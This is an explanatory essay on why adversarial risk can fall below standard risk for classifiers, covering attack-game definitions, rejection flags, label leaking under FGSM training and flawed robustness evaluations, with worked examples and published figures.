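# Why adversarial risk can come out below standard risk

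## Error on ordinary inputs and error under attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Two common measures of how well it works are standard risk and adversarial risk. Standard risk is how often the classifier errs on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Adversarial risk is how often an attacker can make it err by slightly altering those inputs. Researchers began to pay close attention to adversarial risk around 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images that look the same to a person but that neural networks label differently.

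Under most definitions, adversarial risk is never lower than standard risk, as we should expect, since the attacker's role is to cause errors. Under some published definitions it can be lower, depending on small choices about what counts as an error and what the attacker may do.

### Standard risk

In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the basic terms with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict which papayas at the market will be tasty. Each papaya is an input x, described by its colour and softness, and its label is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if it is not. A probability distribution D describes how often each kind of papaya turns up. The newcomer tastes a finite number of papayas and uses the results to form a rule that labels any future papaya. This rule is the hypothesis, h, also called a predictor or classifier.

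In the papaya example a fixed function determines the label, so two papayas of the same colour and softness always taste alike. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly looser set-up, in which D produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, so two papayas with identical descriptions may differ in taste. The correct label is the y that came with the untampered input.

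To score the hypothesis, one compares h(x) with y. The zero-one loss is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. It gives no credit for a near miss and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Standard risk is the average of this loss over D, which is the same as the probability of a mistake:

Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for a pair (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody knows D exactly, so one estimates the risk by counting errors on a sample. If a hypothesis mislabels 70 of 1,000 inputs, its estimated standard risk is 7% and its accuracy is 93%. Chance alone would move the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points either way from one such sample to the next.

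The 1,000 inputs must be ones that were not used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises its training sample, returning the stored label for any input in that sample and 0 for everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training sample, but on a population where half the inputs have the label 1, it errs half the time because it returns 0 for almost every new input.

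### Changing an input within a budget

The attacks considered here take place after training, and the attacker cannot alter the hypothesis. The attacker receives an input x, changes it to x′, and passes x′ to the hypothesis instead. The change is a perturbation, and many papers call the attack an evasion attack.

The change must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and we would learn nothing about the classifier from the answer "dog". So researchers choose a way to measure distance between inputs and give the attacker a budget, the largest distance allowed between x and x′. Garg and colleagues write the budget as b, and many other papers use ε.

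For strings of symbols, the usual measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. An attacker would need a budget of at least 2 to turn one into the other.

The attacker can choose any input within distance b of x, but no others. These inputs form the ball of radius b around x. For five-bit strings and a budget of 1, the ball contains six strings: x itself and the five that differ from it in one position. The ball grows very fast with the budget. For a 100-bit string, a budget of 3 gives 166,751 candidates and a budget of 10 gives about 19 trillion, so the amount of computation available to the attacker can matter.

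Images need other measures, and a common one limits how far any single colour value may move. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every red, green and blue value by up to 8. The Hamming distance can then be very large, since every value may differ, but the picture looks much the same to a person.

Under the most common scoring method, the right answer for x′ is still y, the label of the original input. This is fair only if the budget is too small to change the correct label, and some of the disagreement over definitions starts here.

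### The flag

So far the hypothesis has had to return a label for every input. Garg and colleagues also let it return the flag, a special symbol ⋆ that means roughly "this input looks tampered with". If Y is the set of labels, the possible outputs are now Y together with ⋆. The flag is not a label, and no input has ⋆ as its correct answer.

A flag on an untampered input is therefore always an error, because a mistake means h(x) ≠ y and ⋆ can never equal y. If the 70 mistakes in the earlier count were 50 wrong labels and 20 flags, the standard risk would still be 7%. Flags on untampered inputs are false alarms, which Garg and colleagues accept as long as they are rare.

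Tramèr (2021) uses the same convention in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, but writes the output as ⊥ and calls it a rejection. Rejecting an unperturbed input counts towards the risk.

Classifiers that may decline to answer are much older than this literature, and outside security, researchers often score them differently. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a typical version, in which the model rejects an input if its highest class probability is too low. This may happen because the input is ambiguous or because the training data contained little like it. Raising the threshold leads to more rejections and, ideally, fewer wrong labels among the remaining answers, so researchers usually plot the error rate against the reject rate and choose a point on the curve. In that setting, a rejection and a mistake carry separate penalties. Garg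 and colleagues and Tramèr instead count a rejection of an untampered input as a mistake, which is convenient because it gives a single error rate, but that rate doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

### Why an attacker should only add errors

Without a flag, adversarial risk is usually defined as the average over D of the worst loss the hypothesis incurs anywhere in the ball around each input. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give this as the classical formulation. In their notation, standard risk is the case where the budget is zero and the ball contains only x. For problems with two labels, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes adversarial risk as a penalty of 1 whenever some perturbation can move a point into the opposite class.

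Under this definition, an attacker cannot lower the error rate. Informally, this is because the ball around x contains x, so if the hypothesis already gets x wrong, the attacker can leave x unchanged and the error remains.

Of the same 1,000 inputs, the hypothesis gets 70 wrong without any attack. If another 180 that it gets right each have a point within the attacker's budget that it gets wrong, the errors under attack total 250 and the adversarial risk is 25%. Without such points, the adversarial risk would be 7%, the lowest it can be here. A larger budget only adds points to each ball, so it can't lower the risk.

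Measurements fit the expectation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers trained to withstand attack, lists each model's accuracy on ordinary images and under a standard suite of attacks called AutoAttack. Its first-ranked model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has an accuracy of 93.68% on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack, so its standard risk is 6.32% and its adversarial risk is 26.29%. A model with no special training is slightly more accurate on ordinary images, at 94.78%, but its accuracy falls to 0.0% under attack. Every model on the list is less accurate under attack. The smallest drop is about 12 percentage points, for a small network with an accuracy of only 44.73% on ordinary images.

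The same holds for averages over larger groups. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the figures for 186 such models. The averages, converted from accuracies to error rates, are as follows.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Models | Errors on ordinary images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 12.51% | 46.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in Euclidean distance | 20 | 8.21% | 23.64% |
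| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 33.39% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 26.88% | 53.31% |

Bunzel complains that papers on robustness seldom report a third figure, the accuracy of a comparable model without the defence. This is a fair point about how much accuracy a defence loses. Whether adversarial risk is lower than standard risk is a separate question, because both risks are measured on the same hypothesis.

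Measured adversarial risk can be too low, because a better attack than the one used may cause more errors. One RobustBench entry kept an accuracy of 18.50% against AutoAttack but only 7.40% against a stronger attack. Better attacks correct this measurement error. Under certain definitions, though, adversarial risk can be lower than standard risk even when the attack is always the best one permitted.

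### The puzzle

The informal argument assumes that the attacker may leave the input unchanged, and that any error on an unchanged input also counts as a success for the attacker. A definition of adversarial risk can easily fail to guarantee one or the other, even though both seem obvious.

Pydi and Jog observe that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, even for two labels and a simple distance. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, describe a definition that counts only inputs on which the attacker can change the hypothesis's answer, so it leaves out wrong answers that the attacker cannot change. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose another that subtracts the mistakes the hypothesis already makes without an attack. Under either definition, adversarial risk can be lower than standard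 risk, but the two risks then count different kinds of event.

The reversal is harder to notice when the hypothesis can raise a flag, because the definition behind it looks natural. A flag is an error on an ordinary input but a success for the defence on a tampered one, since the attack has been detected. It therefore seems reasonable to count a win for the attacker only when the hypothesis gives a wrong label and raises no flag. Under that rule, a false alarm adds to standard risk but not to adversarial risk.

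Garg and colleagues made this observation in a paper that appeared in 2019 and then in the proceedings of the 2020 Algorithmic Learning Theory conference. They define an attack game in which the attacker tries to make the hypothesis fail, and they remark that the simple rule for winning could put adversarial risk below ordinary risk, which they call "counter intuitive". They avoid this by splitting the rule into two cases, one for inputs the attacker has changed and one for inputs the attacker has left unchanged.

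## The attack game and the supremum over attackers

Whether adversarial risk can fall below standard risk depends partly on whether the definition lets the attacker leave an input unchanged. Garg and colleagues define adversarial risk through a two-player game, a format they take from cryptography. Cryptographers judge a digital signature scheme, for instance, by imagining an adversary who can get valid signatures on any messages they choose. The adversary wins by producing a valid signature on a message they never submitted. The scheme is secure if no adversary with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

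### How the game runs

The players are a challenger, who trains and runs the classifier, and an attacker. One round goes as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training sample from D and runs the learning algorithm on it, which produces the hypothesis h.
2. The challenger draws a fresh pair (x, y) from D and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker returns an input x′. Before doing so, the attacker may submit other inputs to h and see its outputs, and may draw more labelled examples from D.
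4. The challenger decides who has won. If x′ = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ differs from x, the attacker wins when x′ is within distance b of x and h(x′) is neither y nor the flag.

The attacker receives the correct label in step 2, so a single query shows whether h already gets x wrong. Queries reveal only h's outputs. Garg and colleagues note that one could strengthen the attacker by giving it the full description of h, which researchers call white-box access. Many attacks on neural networks need this access because they calculate how the network's output responds to each pixel.

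Step 4 has separate rules for unchanged and changed inputs because the classifier can raise a flag, as the next section explains. For a classifier that never raises one, the two rules are the same, and the attacker wins if x′ is within the budget and h labels it wrongly.

The result of a round depends on the random draws of the training sample and the pair (x, y), and on any random choices the attacker makes. Pr[A wins] is the probability that attacker A wins, taken over all three. To assess an existing classifier, one holds h fixed and starts at step 2.

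If training is feasible and D is easy to sample from, people can play this game. Someone whose attacker beats h in 30% of rounds can demonstrate that by playing. But they can't demonstrate by playing that 30% is the most any attacker could achieve, because that claim includes attackers nobody has tried.

### The supremum and the classes of attackers

Adversarial risk is always relative to a class of attackers, C:

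AdvRisk(h; C) = sup Pr[A wins], over all attackers A in C.

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no attacker in the class exceeds in winning probability. With finitely many attackers, it is the highest winning probability, but an infinite class may have no best attacker. If the first attacker wins 20% of the time, the second 25%, the third 26.7%, and the k-th (30 − 10/k)%, the supremum is 30%, although no attacker reaches it.

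An attacker in this definition is a complete strategy, fixed before the challenger draws x. The strategy may still treat different inputs differently, and may depend on y and on h's answers.

Garg and colleagues use three kinds of class:

- **One fixed attacker.** The class has a single member, and the adversarial risk is that attacker's winning probability.
- **All b-bounded attackers.** These may use any strategy that keeps x′ within distance b of x, with no limit on computation.
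- **All b-bounded circuits of size s.** A circuit is a network of elementary logic gates, and its size is the number of gates, so s limits how much the attacker can compute. Some of the gates may send queries to h.

Garg and colleagues mention another class of attackers, those who can alter only a certain part of an image, such as someone who can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot repaint it.

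### Why doing nothing sets a floor

The trivial attacker, I, returns x′ = x for every input. The rule for unchanged inputs then applies in every round, so I wins exactly when h(x) ≠ y:

Pr[I wins] = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] = Risk(h).

This holds with or without flags, because a false alarm both adds to the standard risk and gives I a win.

Now take any class C that contains I. The supremum is at least as large as the winning probability of every attacker in the class, including I, so

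AdvRisk(h; C) ≥ Pr[I wins] = Risk(h).

The class of all b-bounded attackers contains I for every budget, including zero, because x is at distance 0 from itself. The class of b-bounded circuits also contains I if s is large enough for a circuit to copy its input. In both cases, adversarial risk cannot be lower than standard risk.

A similar argument shows that enlarging a class never lowers its adversarial risk. If no attacker in the larger class wins more than 30% of the time, then no attacker in the smaller class does either, since they all belong to the larger one. A bigger budget or circuit size adds attackers and removes none. For a given budget,

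Risk(h) ≤ AdvRisk(h; b-bounded circuits of size s) ≤ AdvRisk(h; all b-bounded attackers).

The last two figures can differ greatly if harmful changes exist but take too much computation to find. Garg and colleagues use this gap to build classifiers that only attackers with unlimited computing power can fool.

### An attacker who lowers the error rate

If the class leaves out the trivial attacker, adversarial risk can fall below standard risk, even if h never raises a flag. Suppose that h sorts ten equally likely photographs and mislabels two of them because they are too dark. An attacker brightens every photograph by the same amount, within the budget. h now labels the two dark photographs correctly but mislabels a third that was already bright, so it makes one error instead of two.

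| Photographs | h on the original | h on the brightened copy | Attacker's better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (dark) | Wrong | Right | Leave unchanged |
| 3 (bright) | Right | Wrong | Brighten |
| 4 to 10 | Right | Right | Neither wins |
| **Error rate** | **20%** | **10%** | **30%** |

The standard risk is 20%, but this attack lowers the error rate to 10%, which is the adversarial risk for the class that contains only this attacker.

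Adding the trivial attacker to the class raises the adversarial risk to 20%, the larger of the two attackers' winning probabilities. The adversarial risk can then no longer fall below the standard risk, but the 20% doesn't include the third photograph, because each attacker has to treat all ten photographs alike. An attacker who can choose whether to brighten each photograph leaves the first two alone and brightens the third, winning on three photographs out of ten, or 30%.

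Let r be the standard risk, p the share of inputs on which the change repairs an error, and q the share on which it causes one. The fixed attacker wins with probability r − p + q, which is below r whenever p is greater than q. If the class also contains the trivial attacker, the supremum is the larger of r and r − p + q. An attacker that chooses the better move for each input wins with probability r + q, because it never repairs an error.

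An attacker who tosses a coin for each photograph to decide whether to brighten it wins 15% of the time, halfway between 10% and 20%. The attacker can reach 30% only by knowing which photographs to leave alone.

We can improve any fixed attacker by having it first query h on the original input x. If h misclassifies x, the improved attacker returns x unchanged and wins. Otherwise, it does whatever the original attacker would have done. Garg and colleagues point out in a footnote that we can assume attackers behave this way. The improved attacker needs only one more query and a comparison with y, and it wins at least as often as either the original attacker or the trivial one. The adversarial risk over any class containing such an attacker is therefore at least the standard risk, even if the class doesn't contain the trivial attacker.

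### Worst case by strategy and worst case by input

The figures of 20% and 30% come from taking the worst case at different stages of the calculation. To get 20%, one works out each attacker's average over the ten photographs and then takes the higher average. To get 30%, one takes the worse outcome for each photograph and then averages. With the zero-one loss, the two calculations are:

- by strategy: the supremum, over attackers A, of the average loss at the point A returns;
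- by input: the average, over inputs x, of the worst loss at any point available from x.

The game uses the first calculation. The classical definition for a classifier without a flag uses the second.

The input-wise figure is never the lower of the two, as long as both allow the same changes. The loss at any point an attacker returns for x is at most the worst loss available from x, and averaging preserves this inequality. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves a version of the inequality for attackers who shift the whole distribution of inputs without moving any point by more than ε.

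The two figures are equal if the class contains an attacker who picks a worst available point for every input. With two moves for each of ten photographs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. One of them wins on all three vulnerable photographs, so the supremum is 30%, the same as the input-wise figure. More generally, the class of all b-bounded attackers contains such an attacker, because every combination of permitted choices is a strategy in the class.

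The figures can differ when the class excludes some combinations. This happens with a single fixed attack, with a short list of attacks, or with attackers who must make the same change to every input. It can also happen when attackers have limited computation, since most inputs might have a harmful x′ nearby that no attacker in the class can find. The input-wise figure would count those inputs as errors, whereas the game counts an error only if the attacker returns the harmful point.

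If there are infinitely many possible inputs, measurability is also a problem, because probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. Pydi and Jog show that even when the set of inputs that h assigns to a label is measurable, the set of inputs that an attacker can push into it may not be, so the input-wise average might be undefined. They solve this by assigning probabilities to more sets. For two labels and the zero-one loss, they prove that the input-wise figure equals the supremum over all attackers within the budget, and that some attacker attains it. For other losses, they need an extra continuity condition to prove the same. Measurability is not a problem for digital images of a fixed size, since there are only finitely many of them.

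### What a fixed attack measures

A sample of a few hundred or a few thousand inputs is enough to estimate standard risk. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that sampling doesn't work for the worst case, which usually takes too much computation to find exactly. The paper compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of showing any difference between them, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it.

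Researchers therefore run particular attacks and count the errors. Each error rate estimates Pr[A wins] for one attacker, which is a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on the adversarial risk of any class containing that attacker. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the common attacks as a tractable substitute for the true adversarial risk and warn that a model may end up doing well only on the substitute. Using a different type of attack, they cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

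If the measured error under attack is below the standard risk, the attack gives a weaker lower bound on adversarial risk than leaving the inputs unchanged. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a large reversal of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a neural network on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For each pixel value, FGSM computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss on the correct label, then moves all the values by ε in those directions in a single step.

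They tested the network on 50,000 other images with the same attack. For comparison, they trained and tested a second network with a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, without using the correct label. The table gives the error rates, with ε on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack used in training and testing | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
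|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.4% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Least likely class | 22.7% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

At ε = 8, FGSM cut the first network's error rate by more than half. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to alter the image, and the alteration is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label or took many small steps instead of one.

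*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack does not receive the correct label. It attributes the effect to training on one-step attacks, after which a small move in the attack's chosen direction can slightly reduce the network's loss. The two papers differ on how much the correct label matters, but under either explanation, the attack fails to find the worst point in the ball.

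The first network's error rate also falls as ε rises from 2 to 8, although a larger budget should never lower adversarial risk. This is consistent because each column tests a different fixed attacker. FGSM moves pixels by the full ε wherever it can, so at ε = 8 it cannot make the smaller change. The network's adversarial risk at a budget of 8 is the supremum over all attackers within that budget. These include the one that moves pixels by 2, so the risk is at least 13.8%. They also include the trivial attacker, which raises the lower bound to 23.4%.

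An attacker who chose between FGSM at ε = 8 and doing nothing, whichever was worse for the network on each image, would cause an error rate between 23.4% and 34.7%. The upper figure is the sum of the two error rates and would apply only if FGSM had corrected every original error and all of its 11.3% were new ones. The two error rates alone do not determine where in this range the attacker's error rate would fall.

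A lower bound from a fixed attack can be very loose even without a reversal. In a separate experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, a network trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack misclassified 26.1% of images under that attack at ε = 16. When they ran the attack in many small steps, with the same budget, against a network trained the same way, the error rate was 98.5%.

Label leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an earlier classifier of handwritten digits and found that it leaked labels on 79 of 10,000 test images. The leak had been hidden in the overall error rate, which still rose because the attack caused many more than 79 errors.

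### Warning signs in an evaluation

Kurakin and colleagues divided accuracy under attack by accuracy on ordinary images. They wrote that they would never expect a successful attack to give a ratio above 1, since the adversary would then be "actually helpful", and they attributed such ratios to defective attacks.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, applied the same reasoning to SABRE, a defence published at a leading security conference that filters inputs before classifying them. On a dataset of spoken commands, its designers reported an accuracy of 83.57% with no attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under a 20-step attack, which correspond to error rates of 16.43%, 8.79% and 4.32%. Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the results and an evaluation checklist, asked it to identify something concerning, and confirmed that GPT-4's objection to these figures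 was correct.

The designers replied that SABRE filters more strongly when an input is noisier, so an attack may lead it to remove noise already in the original recording. They also said that a multi-step attack is guaranteed to beat a single-step one only if it skips inputs the classifier already gets wrong, which standard attack programs do not do. Both points describe attacks that repair errors, like the brightening of the dark photographs, and could explain the figures. But 4.32% is still not a reasonable estimate of adversarial risk, because an attacker who did nothing would win 16.43% of the time. In Carlini's own tests on images, a corrected attack reduced SABRE's accuracy to 0%.

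Several tests in the checklist from Carlini and colleagues follow from the rule that a larger class of attackers cannot have a lower adversarial risk. Multi-step attacks should succeed more often than single-step attacks. Attackers with white-box access should do at least as well as those who can only send queries, since they can ignore the extra information. Success should rise with the budget, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit on the change, because the attacker can replace the input with one that has a different label. If a result breaks one of these rules, the stronger attacker is not using all its options, and the measured risk is too low.

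No defence can do better than guessing if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey. A reported accuracy well above chance at that budget shows that the attack has failed.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks input by input. An evaluator who has run several attacks should count an input as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all of them, and then average over inputs. Computing the accuracy under each attack separately and reporting the lowest is less informative. If the two attacks are brightening and doing nothing, the ten photographs give an accuracy of 70% by the first method and 80% by the second. Carlini and colleagues say the two results are often very close in practice, as one would expect if one attack is much stronger than the rest. Including the unaltered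 input among the attacks takes almost no extra computation and guarantees that the combined error rate is no lower than the standard risk on the same sample.

### Bounds for a specified set of changes

Running attacks gives only lower bounds. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain an upper bound as well, and for some kinds of model, this requires only the training data. In the paper's main example, the model predicts a number instead of a label. It returns an interval for each input u and makes an error if the true value y is outside that interval. Together, the intervals form a band.

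The user specifies a region A of permitted shifts to the data point (u, y). The adversarial risk is the probability that at least one of these shifts takes the point outside the band. This definition uses the worst case for each input separately, and it equals the ordinary risk if the only permitted shift is zero.

To bound this risk, Campi and colleagues count the training points that some permitted shift takes outside the band, which makes them errors under attack. They also count any point that lies exactly on the edge of the band, or that has a shifted copy used in training that does. The number of these points indicates how closely the model was fitted to its training data, and so how far the errors on that data may understate the true risk. A formula turns the count into lower and upper bounds that hold at a confidence level the user chooses, whatever the distribution of the data.

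The experiment used 500 artificial data points, with small disks as the regions. Some models trained on only the original points, and others also trained on four shifted copies of each. A narrower band is more informative but leaves more points outside it. All the bounds below hold with at least 99.99% confidence.

| Model | Ordinary risk | Risk under the permitted shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original points, wider band | 0 to 5.5% | 1.6% to 11% |
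| Original points, narrower band | 1.3% to 9.9% | 7.2% to 22% |
| Shifted copies, wider band | At most 3.9% | 0 to 5.5% |
| Shifted copies, narrower band | At most 11% | 2.5% to 13% |
| Copies shifted beyond the disks, widest band | At most 4.4% | At most 4.4% |

The adversarial risk is by definition at least as high as the ordinary risk, because each disk includes its centre, where the shift is zero. The bounds alone would not prove this, because the intervals within a row often overlap.

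The definition also allows regions that exclude the zero shift, and adversarial risk can then fall below standard risk again. Suppose the band extends 0.4 above and below its centre line, and the only permitted shift lowers y by 0.2. A point 0.5 above the line is an error without an attack, but the shift brings it to 0.3, inside the band. If the shift moves more points into the band at the top than it pushes out at the bottom, adversarial risk is lower than standard risk. Adding the zero shift to the region prevents this, just as adding the trivial attacker to the class does in the game.

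## How flags push adversarial risk below standard risk

Adversarial risk can fall below standard risk when the attacker has to change every input. If the hypothesis h can raise a flag, this can also happen when the attacker may leave inputs unchanged and always makes the best move available. The cause is then the rule for deciding who wins a round. Under the simplest rule, the attacker wins only when h returns an accepted wrong label, which is any output other than the correct label or the flag. A false alarm therefore adds to the standard risk but does not give the attacker a win.

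### Four shares of the inputs

Given an untampered input, h returns the correct label, returns a wrong label or raises a flag. Let e be the share of inputs that get a wrong label and s the share that get a flag. Both count as errors, so

Risk(h) = e + s.

Now suppose an attacker has a budget b and unlimited computing power. Some inputs that h labels correctly lie within distance b of a point where h returns an accepted wrong label, so the attacker can win by moving them there. Let g be these inputs' share of all inputs.

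The attacker can also win on some inputs that h would have flagged. For example, h might flag a photograph because it is unusually dark, and the attacker might brighten it until h accepts it under the wrong label. Let t be the share of all inputs that h flags when untampered but that the attacker can alter so that h accepts them under a wrong label. These are all flagged inputs, so t is at most s.

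### The single-rule score

The single-rule score applies the simple rule to whatever the attacker returns, changed or not. The attacker's best strategy is to leave an input alone if h already gives it a wrong label, and otherwise to look for an accepted wrong label within the budget. This wins on shares e, g and t of the inputs. No strategy can win on the rest, because h returns either the correct label or the flag at every point within reach. Therefore

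single-rule score = e + g + t.

The single-rule score is below the standard risk, e + s, exactly when g + t is smaller than s. In other words, the false alarms that the attacker cannot exploit, s − t, must outnumber the correctly labelled inputs that the attacker can convert, g.

Suppose that of 1,000 untampered inputs, h labels 930 correctly, labels 20 wrongly and flags 50. The attacker can turn 15 of the correctly labelled inputs and 5 of the flagged ones into accepted wrong labels. The standard risk is (20 + 50)/1,000, or 7%. The single-rule score is (20 + 15 + 5)/1,000, or 4%. The score is lower even though the attacker causes 20 more wrong labels, because the other 45 false alarms no longer count as errors.

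With a budget of zero, the attacker can't convert anything, so g and t are both zero and the score is e, or 2% in the example. The trivial attacker has the same winning probability, because it no longer wins on the 50 flagged inputs. Including the trivial attacker in the class therefore guarantees that adversarial risk is at least e, instead of at least e + s.

Most of the usual checks for a faulty attack would pass here. The score rises with the budget, and a stronger attacker never does worse than a weaker one. The exception is the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy on ordinary images, which Kurakin and colleagues computed. If we count everything except an accepted wrong label as a success under attack, the ratio is 96% to 93%, which is above 1. They would have suspected a defective attack, but the attack in this example is perfect, and the ratio exceeds 1 because the two percentages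 count flags differently.

### Adding flags

Replacing some of a hypothesis's labels with flags can remove accepted wrong labels but cannot create any, so the single-rule score cannot rise. The standard risk cannot fall, because a flag on an untampered input is an error whether the label it replaced was right or wrong. If adding flags changes the gap between the two figures, it can therefore only move them towards a reversal or widen an existing one.

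A hypothesis that flags every input is easy to build but useless. It never returns a label, so e, g and t are all 0 and s is 1. Its single-rule score is 0, the best possible, while its standard risk is 1, the worst possible. Even an unlimited budget would not help the attacker, because no input receives a wrong label.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, use the single-rule score as their measure of adversarial error and point out that flagging everything is a degenerate solution, with a score of 0. To fix this, they judge a classifier by its standard risk plus λ times its single-rule score, where a larger λ puts more weight on attacks. Flagging everything then scores 1.

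A hypothesis beats the one that flags everything only if λ is less than its accuracy on untampered inputs divided by its single-rule score. In the 1,000-input example the limit is 93/4, or about 23, which allows a wide range of λ. The limit can be much lower for harder problems.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) study classifiers that can abstain on problems with two labels. They conclude that such a classifier can become more robust, by their measure, only if its ordinary performance gets worse, whatever method one uses to choose where it abstains.

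### A measured reversal

Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest classifier shows the effect on real images. They trained a network to withstand attack, then added a rule that raises a flag if the network's margin at an input is at most a chosen threshold. The margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the network changes its answer. If the margin is above the threshold, the classifier returns the network's label. The idea is that most ordinary images should be far from a boundary between labels, whereas an attacker usually pushes an image only just across one.

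The CIFAR-10 experiments used five thresholds, from zero to 8/255, with a budget of 8/255 per colour value. The table shows three of them. At a threshold of zero, the classifier never raises a flag.

| Threshold | Wrong label, no attack | Flag, no attack | Standard risk | Single-rule score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 7.0% | 30.1% | 37.1% | 29.2% |
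| 8/255 | 2.6% | 47.7% | 50.3% | 11.7% |

With no flags, the attack more than doubles the error rate. With a threshold of 4/255, the single-rule score is about 8 percentage points below the standard risk, and with 8/255 it is almost 39 points below. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained eight networks that learn where to abstain during training, and four of those show a reversal too.

The figures in the last column come from particular attacks, so a better attack might raise them. But a theorem in the same paper implies that no attack can raise adversarial risk above standard risk if the threshold is at least half the budget and the classifier computes its margins exactly.

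The proof gives each input a signed margin, which is positive if the network labels the input correctly and negative otherwise. F(r) is the share of untampered inputs whose signed margin is below r, and γ is the threshold.

1. The classifier errs on an untampered input if the network's label is wrong or the margin is too small. Either way, the signed margin is no more than γ, so the standard risk is F(γ), ignoring inputs exactly at the threshold.
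2. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker needs a point whose signed margin is below −γ. At such a point the network is wrong and too far from a boundary for the classifier to raise a flag.
3. Moving an input by a distance of at most ε changes its signed margin by at most ε. The attacker can therefore succeed only if the original signed margin was below ε − γ, and the single-rule score is at most F(ε − γ).

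If γ is at least ε/2, then ε − γ is no larger than γ, so F(ε − γ) is no larger than F(γ). The single-rule score therefore cannot exceed the standard risk under any attack. At a threshold of 8/255, which equals the whole budget, the limit on the score is F(0), the network's original error rate of 22.9%. This is less than half the standard risk of 50.3%.

Computing the margin of a neural network exactly takes too much work, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimated it by attacking each input and checking whether the network's answer changed. The guarantee does not strictly apply to the classifiers they tested.

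These results also show that the limit on λ in the weighted sum can be low. The classifier with no flags beats flagging everything only if λ is below about 1.5, and the one with the largest threshold only if λ is below about 4.2. At λ = 5, a classifier that flags every image would score better than all three in the table. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest a high λ for uses where safety matters most and abstaining does little harm, but if λ is too high, flagging every image scores best, which amounts to having no classifier.

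### The two-case rule

Garg and colleagues avoid the reversal through the rules of their attack game. The attacker wins if the model accepts an input and labels it wrongly, and a flag counts as a win only if the input is unchanged.

Their reason is that a flag is supposed to mean that h has detected tampering. If the input was changed, the flag is correct and the attack has failed, but if the input was unchanged, the flag is a false alarm and should count as an error.

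The two-case score has a simple formula. For attackers with budget b and unlimited computing power, it equals the standard risk plus g. To prove this, consider each kind of untampered input in turn:

- If h gives x a wrong label, the attacker returns x unchanged and wins. These inputs contribute e.
- If h flags x, the attacker again returns x unchanged and wins. These inputs contribute s.
- If h labels x correctly, returning x unchanged loses. The attacker can win only by moving x to an accepted wrong label, which is possible for a share g of all inputs.

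Adding these gives

two-case score = e + s + g = Risk(h) + g.

Since g cannot be negative, the two-case score is never below the standard risk. At a budget of zero, g is zero and the two are equal. The share t doesn't appear because the attacker already wins on every flagged input by doing nothing.

In the example, the two rules give the following results.

| h's output on the untampered input | Inputs | Attacker's wins under the single rule | Attacker's wins under the two-case rule |
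|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 930 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong label | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Flag | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **40 (4%)** | **85 (8.5%)** |

The two scores always differ by s − t, the false alarms that the attacker cannot turn into wrong labels. They are equal when there are no such false alarms, such as when h never flags an untampered input. This is why Garg and colleagues can safely use the single-rule formula in one of their proofs. The classifier there flags an input only when its digital signature is invalid, and every untampered input has a valid signature.

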